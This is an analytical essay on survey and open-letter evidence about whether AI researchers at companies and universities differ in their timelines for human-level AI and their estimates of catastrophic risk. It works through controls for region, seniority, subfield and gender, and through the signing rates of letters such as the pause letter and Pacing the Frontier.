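Official documents are worse evidence of what leaders believe. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list anything that might go badly wrong, so lawyers would probably want this warning included even if every executive put the risk at 0.1%.

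Counting staff separately from leaders doesn't make the two groups' views independent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how chief executive Dario Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". An employee who has heard these talks for two years may repeat his forecast in a staff poll without having reached it independently.

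This makes the 91% weaker evidence about 2030 than the number of replies suggests, though it remains a fair record of what the respondents think. If the errors in any two people's forecasts have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts is only about as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors in 1,334 employees' forecasts have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, averaging those forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 20 independent ones. Professors who read the same papers and go to the same conferences will have correlated errors too, so this is no reason to prefer their forecasts.

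## Checking whether the gap survives controls

Suppose that 40% of language-model researchers and 15% of other AI researchers expect HLMI by 2035, whoever employs them. If 80% of company researchers and 30% of academics work on language models, the shares expecting HLMI by 2035 are:

- industry: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%
- academia: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 15% = 22.5%

A survey would correctly find a gap of 12.5 percentage points, even though language-model researchers at companies and universities have the same views, because the whole gap comes from the different mix of research fields in each sector. If an analyst reweighted the academics so that 80% of them worked on language models, the figure for both sectors would be 35%.

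When people in the same specialty agree across sectors, the size of the gap is

composition gap = difference in shares × difference in views.

Here that is 0.5 × 25 points = 12.5 points. A characteristic can therefore create a gap between the sectors only if it goes with different forecasts and is more common in one sector. The published surveys report a fair amount about which characteristics go with different forecasts, but very little about how common each is in each sector. We can still work out how much a characteristic's frequency would have to differ between the sectors to produce a given gap.

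### Region

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. For this to create a five-year gap between industry and academia, the share of people with Asian first degrees would have to be about 45 percentage points higher in industry. That is hard to believe. A more modest difference of 10 points would create a gap of about one year. (These sums treat the forecast dates as simple averages, so they are only rough.)

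The regional gap was much larger in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a wait of 30 years among respondents educated in Asia and 74 years among those educated in North America. Its regression held seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question fixed, and the North American wait was still about 2.9 times as long. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a wait about 38% shorter for people educated in Asia than for those educated in North America. (Their own figure of 49% again seems to read a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage.)

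The regional gap in 2016 was small for nearer milestones. Respondents educated in Asia and North America put the automation of truck driving 10.2 and 10.6 years away, respectively, but put FAOL 104 and 169 years away. Respondents educated in Europe gave the earliest date of the three groups for automating AI researchers. So respondents educated in Asia did not generally favor early dates, and an adjustment for region that matters for HLMI may have no effect on a forecast about 2028.

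In 2023, the median answer to the direct questions about extinction also varied by region, at 10% among respondents educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. But on the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and the median for an extremely good outcome was 15% among respondents educated in Asia, compared with 10% among those educated in North America. I wouldn't read the higher extinction estimate as a sign that researchers educated in Asia are generally more pessimistic.

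All these figures classify people by where they took their first degree. Many of those educated in Asia now work elsewhere, so the figures don't show what researchers at Chinese companies expect.

### Seniority

Seniority seems to have little effect on forecasts. In the 2016 regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority was associated with a 10% longer predicted wait for HLMI, but the 95% interval ran from 15% shorter to 42% longer. In 2019, by contrast, people who had finished their first degrees longer ago predicted slightly shorter waits. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citation count.

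These results don't rule out seniority distorting a comparison between the sectors. If academics were half a standard deviation more senior than company researchers, and the effect of seniority were at the top of the 2016 interval, seniority alone would make the wait they forecast 19% longer. That is as large as the best estimate of the whole academic effect in 2019.

However, many academics in these surveys are PhD students, so the academic group could easily be the more junior one. If so, and if seniority does lengthen forecasts, adjusting for seniority would widen the gap between industry and academia.

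### Subfield

Forecasts don't differ much between conventional subfields. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2057 for HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares this with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts said 2061 and robotics experts 2065. If the share of machine-learning researchers were 50 percentage points higher in industry than in academia, and the share of roboticists 50 points lower, the gap would be only about four years.

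The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers has historically been much larger. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted a collection of public predictions by the type of person who made them. For predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The most optimistic predictions from the two groups were about five years apart, but the least optimistic were at least 60 years apart. People made these predictions over at least 12 years, so some of the difference could come from when they made them.

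*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked both kinds of researcher the same questions in 2012 and 2013. It surveyed the 100 most-cited living AI authors and people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford. Its definition of HLMI was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since the machine only had to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

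| Forecast | AGI conference attendees | Most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | 2040 | 2050 |
| Mean year for a 50% chance of HLMI | 2073 | 2072 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | 15% | 5% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 90% | 50% |
| Existential catastrophe (mean) | 24% | 8% |

The mean forecasts of AGI specialists and everyone else were almost identical on dates, but the groups differed far more about takeoff and catastrophe. An analyst who applied controls only to a comparison of timelines could miss most of the difference between them.

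The comparison has weaknesses. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, and they were older than the average academic, so the comparison mixes differences in seniority with differences in subfield. The AGI attendees also knew the surveyors, who had hosted the conferences, and were more likely to reply (65%, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors).

Still, the old comparison probably matters more now. Several frontier companies set out to build AGI, so their research staff may resemble the people at those conferences more than they resemble a bank's machine-learning team. AI Impacts points out that if only the people most optimistic about a field enter it, its members' views will lean optimistic even when their forecasts are otherwise unbiased. Someone's choice of subfield can therefore depend on their views about AI, and adjusting for subfield may remove part of the difference in opinion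 we are trying to measure.

The mix of subfields in each sector changes too. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) reports that deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, grew from a negligible share of AI papers in 2012 to about 30% in 2019. At first it made up a larger share of company research than of university research, but universities seem to have caught up. Controlling for deep learning could therefore have narrowed the forecast gap between the sectors in 2014 and had almost no effect in 2019. A survey today would need finer categories, such as training large language models, studying existing ones, and robotics.

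### Gender

Gender could explain a good part of the best-known opinion gap between AI experts at companies and those at universities. In a Pew Research Center survey, the two groups differed by 8 points on whether they expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Men and women differed by 27 points, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting a positive effect. Pew reports the two splits separately, so readers can't compare men at companies with men at universities.

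The overall figure of 56% implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. If women were 15% of the company group and 30% of the university group, gender alone would create a gap of 0.15 × 27 ≈ 4 points, half the gap Pew found. To create all 8 points, the shares would have to differ by about 30 points, which would leave almost no women in the company group. So gender could easily explain half the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, assuming the difference between men and women is about the same in both sectors.

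There is less evidence that gender affects dates. Women expected HLMI somewhat sooner than men in 2016 and 2019, but neither difference was statistically significant, and women made up only about 5% of the 2016 sample. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about a tenth of their sample were women, so the difference can't have moved either sector's average far.

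### Thought and safety work

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9% in 2023, while those who had thought little or very little gave 5%. This could hide a gap between the sectors. Suppose academics who have thought hard put the risk at 12% on average and other academics put it at 6%, and that company researchers are 2 points lower in each case. If two-thirds of company researchers but only one-third of academics have thought hard, the averages are:

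- industry: 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 4% = 8%
- academia: 1/3 × 12% + 2/3 × 6% = 8%

Industry and academia have equal 5% medians in ESPAI, but company researchers could still be less worried, or more worried, than academics who have thought equally hard about the question. Grace and colleagues don't report how much thought the researchers in each sector had given it.

Safety researchers can also distort the comparison. In Field's survey, counting them as industry staff would have reversed the result on catastrophic risk. ESPAI doesn't separate safety researchers, so we can't tell how much they affect its results for either sector.

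### What podcast guests say

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) separate company leaders from technical staff, which the large surveys don't do. They used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks and effects from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, executives and others. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026 and yielded 1,943 conclusions. The models assigned each conclusion one to three topics and labelled it optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each.

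That label is the outcome in their regression. For each type of speaker, the model has one coefficient for the odds of an optimistic rather than a neutral conclusion, and another for the odds of a pessimistic rather than a neutral one. Academics are the reference group, so a coefficient of zero means the same odds as academics. Multiplying the academics' odds by *e* raised to the power of a coefficient gives the odds for that type of speaker. The table shows the version that controls for gender, date and topic.

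| Speaker | Optimistic vs neutral | Pessimistic vs neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Industry leaders | 0.467 (odds × 1.60) | −0.558 (odds × 0.57) |
| Industry technical staff | 0.113 (odds × 1.12) | −0.789 (odds × 0.45) |
| Mixed academic and industry careers | 0.055 (odds × 1.06) | −0.626 (odds × 0.53) |

All three groups were significantly less likely than academics to reach a pessimistic conclusion, but only the leaders were significantly more likely to reach an optimistic one. The leaders' and technical staff's coefficients for optimism differ by only about one standard error, which is too small a difference to conclude that executives promote AI while their engineers stay neutral.

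The odds are easiest to convert into percentages with the simpler version of the model, which leaves out topic. For a male guest at an average date, it implies that 51% of an academic's conclusions would be pessimistic and 29% optimistic. The figures are 35% and 45% for an industry leader, and 35% and 39% for a member of technical staff.

Adding topic to the model widened the gap in pessimism. The coefficient for leaders went from −0.380 to −0.558, and the one for technical staff from −0.610 to −0.789. Company guests may have spent more of their time on topics that attract pessimistic conclusions, which would have hidden part of the gap. But some of the change may be an artefact, because coefficients in this kind of model often grow when analysts add any useful predictor.

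The study gives decent evidence that people from industry sound more positive in public than academics do. It doesn't directly show whether they have shorter timelines, because the outcome measure contains no dates or probabilities, and a pessimistic conclusion could be about deepfakes or monopolies. The regression also doesn't adjust for seniority or subfield, and an "academic" on this podcast may not be an AI researcher, since the guests include the economist Paul Krugman and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman.

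Koçak and colleagues also caution that people's public arguments may not match their private reasoning. This matters most for executives, who have companies to promote. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted nearly all of them, but they did not check the optimistic and pessimistic labels.

Women on the podcast were significantly less likely than men to reach pessimistic conclusions, but among Pew's experts, women were more likely than men to expect AI to harm the country. Applying a gender adjustment from one study to the other could therefore push the estimated gap between industry and academia in the wrong direction.

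Most of the paper is about why optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while only 11% concerned values. The paper paired optimists with pessimists regardless of where they worked, so it doesn't show that industry and academic researchers disagree for the same reasons.

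### The missing regression

None of these studies reports a gap between industry and academia adjusted for both seniority and subfield. Zhang and colleagues come closest for forecasts of dates. Their imprecise estimate of how much longer academics expect to wait rose from 9% to 19% when they added controls such as age and region, which does not support the idea that the gap disappears when we compare similar people.

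A suitable regression would be

log(*T*) = *a* + *b* × industry + *c* × frontier + *d* × seniority + subfield + region + gender + question form + error

Here *T* is the number of years within which the respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. "Industry" is 1 for anyone at a company and 0 for an academic, and "frontier" is 1 only for staff of frontier companies. Each subfield, including safety research, has its own constant, so the model compares company researchers with academics in the same subfield.

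The coefficient *b* measures the gap between academics and industry researchers outside the frontier companies, and *b* + *c* measures the gap between academics and frontier researchers. If *b* were −0.1 and *c* were −0.4, a non-frontier industry researcher would expect a wait about 10% shorter than a similar academic would, and a frontier researcher would expect one about 39% shorter. The analyst should first run the model with only the sectors and the form of the question, then add the other terms and rerun it on the same respondents. The change in *b* and *c* would show how much of each gap came from differences in the makeup of the groups.

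ESPAI's analysts record an answer of "never" as 100 million years. The logarithm of that number is still very large, so a handful of respondents who answer "never" could determine the result. A regression for the median wait would avoid this problem, as would one for the probability each person gives to HLMI by 2040.

The ESPAI sample is large enough to make this check worthwhile. In the 2019 survey, the standard error for the academic coefficient was 0.177. With the 1,714 people who gave HLMI dates in 2023, it would fall to about 0.07 if answers varied as much and the mix of sectors was similar. A difference of about 15%, or roughly three and a half years for a milestone 24 years away, would then be statistically significant. But the team would need to know every respondent's sector and subfield, and it looked up only a few hundred people.

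If almost every researcher who trains the largest language models works for a company, even a large sample will include hardly any academics to compare them with. A regression would still produce an estimate of the gap, but that estimate would depend on assuming that the gap found in other subfields applies to this one.

### Controls that remove the effect

Controlling for a characteristic that results from the job can hide the job's effect on forecasts. Use of unreleased frontier models is the clearest example. Suppose that researchers who use these models expect HLMI in 12 years and everyone else expects it in 20, and that half of company researchers but only 5% of academics use them. The average forecast is then 16 years in industry and 19.6 in academia. Controlling for use of unreleased models removes this 3.6-year gap, even though the jobs may have caused all of it by giving people access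 to the models.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another write-up of the interviews by Field and colleagues, links the divide to organisational culture, incentives and closeness to the newest systems. If that is right, a model that controls for closeness to the newest systems would measure only the effect of the remaining factors, mainly culture and incentives. That estimate would help show whether company researchers interpret the same evidence differently, but reporting it as the full effect of working at a company would be misleading.

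The right controls depend on what the reader wants to know:

- To guess a stranger's forecast from their employer, use the raw gap. It doesn't matter why OpenAI's staff have short timelines if we only want to predict what one of them will say.
- To estimate what taking a company job does to a person's forecast, control for characteristics that were fixed before they took it, such as region of education, gender and the subject of their PhD. Leave out frontier experience.
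- To find out whether people with the same information still disagree, add frontier experience and interpret what remains with care.

Current subfield falls between these cases. Someone may join a company because they already work on language models, or start working on them because the company told them to. Controlling for the subject of their PhD instead avoids the second problem. How much a person has thought about AI risk is also hard to classify, because it may lead them to seek a job at Anthropic or result from working there.

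A better design would follow the same people as they change jobs. If academics who joined companies shortened their timelines by five years while similar academics who stayed in academia shortened theirs by two, the move would be a plausible cause of the extra three years. Differences in gender, education and temperament would matter much less, because the study would compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

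LEAP already surveys the same people repeatedly, but it is too small to track how forecasts change when academics move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 34 of every 1,000 academics left for industry each year in the early 2020s, and LEAP has only 339 experts of all kinds. The forecasts would also have to start well before the move, since some people take a company job because they have just become convinced that powerful AI is close.

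## Reading the affiliations on open letters

Unlike most surveys, which keep their respondents' names private, an open letter shows who signed and usually where they work. Counting the professors and company scientists on the list is no substitute for a poll, though, because the organisers of a letter collect only agreement, while pollsters choose whom to ask and also record the people who disagree.

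A signature shows that someone was willing to back a particular text in public. How much more readers can infer from it depends on the wording, who had the chance to sign, and what they could lose by signing. An OpenAI engineer who criticises the company may risk a job, shares and friendships, while a professor with a permanent post risks little, so the engineer's signature is probably better evidence of strong concern.

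Missing names are harder to interpret. People may not sign because they disagree, because their employer objects, because they dislike one sentence or the organisation behind the letter, or because they never saw it. A missing name is most informative when the person or organisation explains why they didn't sign. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic did not sign a letter about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later it published its own position, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

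The table lists six prominent statements about AI.

| Date | What the signers backed | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI experts and public figures |
| June 2024 | Protection for staff who criticise AI companies | Current and former frontier staff |
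| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Anyone |
| July 2026 | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | Frontier company employees |
| November 2026 | The claim that Anthropic is not a safe AI company | Anyone |

None of these texts includes a probability of catastrophe or the signers' own date for HLMI, so even a perfect count of signers by sector couldn't show whether company researchers or academics expect HLMI sooner.

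### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies.

The institute's website shows 31,810 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports over 50,000 within two months. The lower figure may include only signatures that passed checks, since pranksters had added false names before the launch.

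The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed after nine days. These counts are a poor measure of whether the letter had more support among AI researchers in industry or in academia, because the signers could run any kind of company or teach any subject. One early signer, for example, was a professor of psychiatry.

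Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, tried to find out what the signatures meant. They emailed 143 early signers, including the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly everyone from MIT. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer science professor at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, who runs a small research firm, didn't believe any signer expected a pause. James Koppel, by contrast, thought nobody could safely build systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

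The signatories who replied to Struckman and Kupiec all agreed that companies were moving too fast, and many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. These reasons for signing make it very hard to infer someone's estimate of catastrophic risk from their signature. Struckman and Kupiec don't compare academics with company staff, and people who answer a student's email about a letter may have unusually strong views on it.

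Researchers also had many reasons for not signing. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported objections from experts whose own work the letter cited. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviews the wider criticism of the 2023 letters. Some critics thought the signers were ignoring harms AI was already causing, and others suspected prominent signers of trying to hold back competitors. A professor who declined for either reason might still be very worried about AI.

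Not signing a letter is especially weak evidence of opposing it. *Measuring the Machine* cites a poll by the research group Rethink in which 59% of 2,407 US respondents supported the 2023 letters. If that share held for all US adults, well over 100 million Americans supported the letters, and fewer than one in a thousand of those supporters signed the pause letter.

### The extinction statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the chance that AI wipes out humanity should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

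A short statement gives people fewer reasons to refuse to sign. Signing this one didn't require supporting a pause or accepting that GPT-4 was dangerous, and people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1% to 50% could sign it.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that Meta's Yann LeCun was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had not signed. A Meta researcher who signed was publicly departing from the company's leaders, whereas one at OpenAI was agreeing with the boss. A shortage of Meta names would therefore be weak evidence of what Meta's researchers thought.

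The center's website labels signers "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Of the first 50 names, 29 are listed as AI scientists. Going by the employers beside their names, 15 of the 29 worked at universities, 11 at companies, one at both and two elsewhere. The labels also need careful reading, since the AI scientists include Dario Amodei but not Sam Altman.

### Correcting for who could have signed

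Fifteen academics and eleven company scientists signed. Whether this reflects slightly more concern in academia depends on how many people in each sector could have signed.

Suppose 10,000 researchers hear about a letter, of whom 8,000 are academics and 2,000 work for companies. If 300 academics and 200 company researchers sign, 60% of the signers are academics. But only 3.75% of the academics signed, compared with 10% of the company researchers. The general correction is

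relative rate of signing = (academic signers ÷ company signers) ÷ (eligible academics ÷ eligible company researchers).

Here that gives

(60/40) ÷ (80/20) = 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375.

The academics were only 0.375 times as likely to sign, even though most of the signers were academics.

Applying the correction to the extinction statement requires a base rate, and the available ones disagree badly:

- **Payroll records.** Akcigit and colleagues found that 68% of AI researchers worked outside universities in 2019. The ratio of academics to others was therefore 32/68, or 0.47, and the relative rate is (15/11) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.9.
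- **Conference papers.** *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) classified papers from NeurIPS and found 1,163 with only academic affiliations, 122 with only industry ones and 613 with both. If we split the mixed papers equally, the ratio is about 3.4 to 1, and the relative rate is (15/11) ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.4.

Academics look nearly three times as likely as company scientists to have signed if the base rate comes from the payroll figures, but less than half as likely if it comes from the conference figures. Neither result is a serious estimate, because the center put famous people at the top of its list and the heads of AI companies are famous. But changing the base rate can reverse the conclusion, so we should be suspicious of any claim that a letter shows one sector to be more worried.

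We can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing letters that the same people could have signed, because the base rate is then the same for each letter and cancels out. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (2019) does this for three letters to mathematicians, sorting 1,357 signers by type of institution. Staff and students of less research-intensive institutions made up 57% of those who signed only the first letter, 24% of those who signed only the second and 4% of those who signed only the third.

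We can tell that mathematicians at such institutions preferred the first letter to the third without knowing how many work there. A similar study of AI letters could test whether academics and company researchers prefer different demands, but it couldn't show which sector was more worried overall.

### Thirteen people and a "right to warn"

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2024, is the clearest example of the risks that signers can face. The signers were 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent staff from criticising their employer over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

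Four of the five current employees signed anonymously, compared with two of the eight former employees. None of the current OpenAI employees gave their names. The only named current employee was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also spoke about extinction risk in Palisade's videos two years later.

The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that some feared retaliation. Quartz reported that people who refused to sign OpenAI's agreements lost their equity in the company. With equity at stake, far more staff could easily have agreed with the letter than signed it.

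The letter mentions human extinction as one of several risks, along with inequality and misinformation. An employee could have signed because they thought AI would kill everyone, or because they thought people should be free to criticise their employer. The letter is good evidence of a conflict over secrecy at OpenAI, but we can infer little from it about how likely its staff thought a catastrophe was.

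The letter lists three well-known academics, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, separately as endorsers. Counting them with the 13 signatories would make the group 19% academic, but that figure would be meaningless because the letter was written for company staff.

### A ban that company leaders didn't sign

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures as signatories at launch. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures within the month, and its website now shows 134,015.

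The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign the letter, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did. The leaders' absence doesn't necessarily mean they have changed their minds since 2023. Amodei and Altman could have held the same view of the danger on both dates and still signed only the first statement, because it called extinction risk a priority, which is compatible with building superintelligence, while the second called for a ban.

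Counting signers' employers would be especially uninformative here because the 134,015 signers were drawn from the general public. Even a few thousand AI researchers would be a tiny minority, and the share of professors would mostly reflect how far the news had spread.

### What 1,171 employees can show

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The site later showed 1,171, and Willison recorded 1,324.

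The organisers limited the statement to employees of frontier AI companies, so we can't use it to judge whether company researchers are more worried than academics. No academics signed because none were eligible, so their signing rate is undefined. We don't know how many would have signed a similar letter open to them.

The signers didn't commit themselves to a timeline either. The text says the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", which a signer could accept while thinking the companies were wrong. The signers did agree that there is "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but a "real" risk could mean a probability of 1% or 60%.

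The signatories did not ask for a slowdown either. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of a pause, so it would be wrong to count their signatures with the survey results in which researchers favoured slowing down.

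The personal comments on the website show how much the signers disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought planning was better than panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao compared the race to build self-improving AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depended on slowing it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines mostly wanted people to recognise that companies might need to coordinate.

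Some comments also include more about timelines than the statement does. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that frontier companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote that she kept being surprised by how fast the technology advanced, no matter how often she updated her predictions. But only 76 of the 1,171 signers commented, and they probably felt more strongly than the rest.

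The statement shows that concern about losing control of AI extends beyond the companies' critics and a few dissidents inside them. More than three-quarters of the first-day signers gave their names, while only one of the five current employees who signed in 2024 did.

Signing had become much safer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The increase in names therefore doesn't show how much more worried staff had become. Anthropic employees may even have felt pressure to sign, since they could have wondered who would notice a missing name.

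### Comparing companies

We can use an employee letter to compare companies if we know how many people each one employs. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000. If OpenAI was still below 10,000 in July, at least 3.3% of its staff signed on the first day. The figure for Alphabet was about 0.1%, but most of its employees don't work on AI, so we can infer very little about Google DeepMind from it.

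Anthropic received 1,334 replies to its staff poll in August, so its 533 signers were at most about 40% of its staff. Its signing rate would be lower than OpenAI's only if it employed more than 1.6 times as many people as OpenAI (533 ÷ 330 signers), which seems unlikely. The high rate fits Anthropic's reputation for attracting people who worry about AI, though its chief executive's signature could also explain part of it.

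These rates cover all kinds of staff. The signers include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as people who train models. Comparing researchers would require sorting the signers by job and finding the number of researchers at each company, but about a quarter of the signers are anonymous, and many of the others give no job title.

Comparing two letters signed by staff at the same companies doesn't require knowing how many people each company employs. An early list of signers for a February 2026 letter calling for limits on military AI included more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees, or about four Google signers for each OpenAI signer. The July ratio was about 0.58. Relative to OpenAI staff, Google staff were roughly seven times as likely to sign the February letter as the July one (4 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 6.9).

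The subject of a letter and the attitude of management can evidently change the mix of signatories' employers by a large factor, even when staff at both Google and OpenAI are eligible to sign. Google staff are very unlikely to have become seven times less worried about AI in the five months between February and July. Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year before the February letter, which gave its employees a reason to sign, while OpenAI's leaders helped with the July statement. The February signatures were also counted before everyone had seen the letter.

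### The chief executives ask to slow down

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. In September, after resigning, he told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". The text of the July statement gave readers no way to tell his view apart from Sawyer's.

Several company heads called for a slowdown soon afterwards. TechRadar covered them in an article also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei argued that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if companies used the time for alignment work. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that standards and regulation weren't ready.

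Amodei didn't give a date in that argument, but it suggests a fairly short timeline. An extra year or two would matter much less to someone who expected those levels of capability in 2050.

The sceptics mostly questioned whether a slowdown was wise or possible. President Trump objected that it would help China catch up. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" after Amodei described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, was at first inclined to think the calls were "purely performative", but then decided that their sincerity hardly mattered because the United States and China both had enormous incentives to keep going.

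None of these replies contains a competing forecast, so the September exchange is weak evidence about whether people outside the companies have longer timelines.

The Future of Life Institute questioned Anthropic's sincerity in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It quoted Amodei's view that AI should improve itself "very carefully, if at all" and contrasted this with Anthropic's statement in its share-offering documents that Claude was writing more than 90% of its own code. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's executives of having "two faces".

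That is a serious criticism of Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't settle what the executives believe. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, yet do better by racing whatever its rivals do. An executive who sincerely fears the race would then call for a general slowdown and keep building, but so would one who has no such fear and just wants to look responsible or hopes that new rules will keep smaller competitors out.

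To distinguish between them, we need to look at what a company does when its rivals don't follow. Anthropic unilaterally promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. If it keeps that promise, it will take on some burden and risk of embarrassment, so this is better evidence of sincerity than the essay alone. Slowing its own research would be much better evidence, but Anthropic didn't promise that.

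### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, using safety as a brand, weakening its own commitments and lobbying for rules that suited it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

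The signers' opinions about AI vary widely. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon is known for campaigning to speed AI up. Both can object to Anthropic's behaviour, so their signatures are almost no evidence of how likely either thinks catastrophe is.

Ten of the first 21 names on the website are listed with a university post, but seven of those ten are professors of law, economics, physics or psychology. A newspaper could truthfully report that many academics signed, but readers might wrongly assume that most of them study AI.

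Company researchers' signatures are even harder to interpret. By signing, Anthropic's employees would have been denouncing their own company just before a share sale that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Some researchers at other AI companies might gain if investors thought less of Anthropic. We'd expect few signatures from Anthropic's employees and many from those other researchers even if they all had the same opinion.

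Checking a statement's wording against the original is also useful. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) uses the same text as the statement's website. The Future of Life Institute announced the statement on the same day, but quoted a line about curbing "Anthropic's political influence" that isn't in the published version. It also wrote that experts agree the pursuit of self-improving AI "could cost millions of lives", which the signers had not said. Someone who read only the announcement would think the signers had made a much stronger claim about risk.

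### Where signatures help

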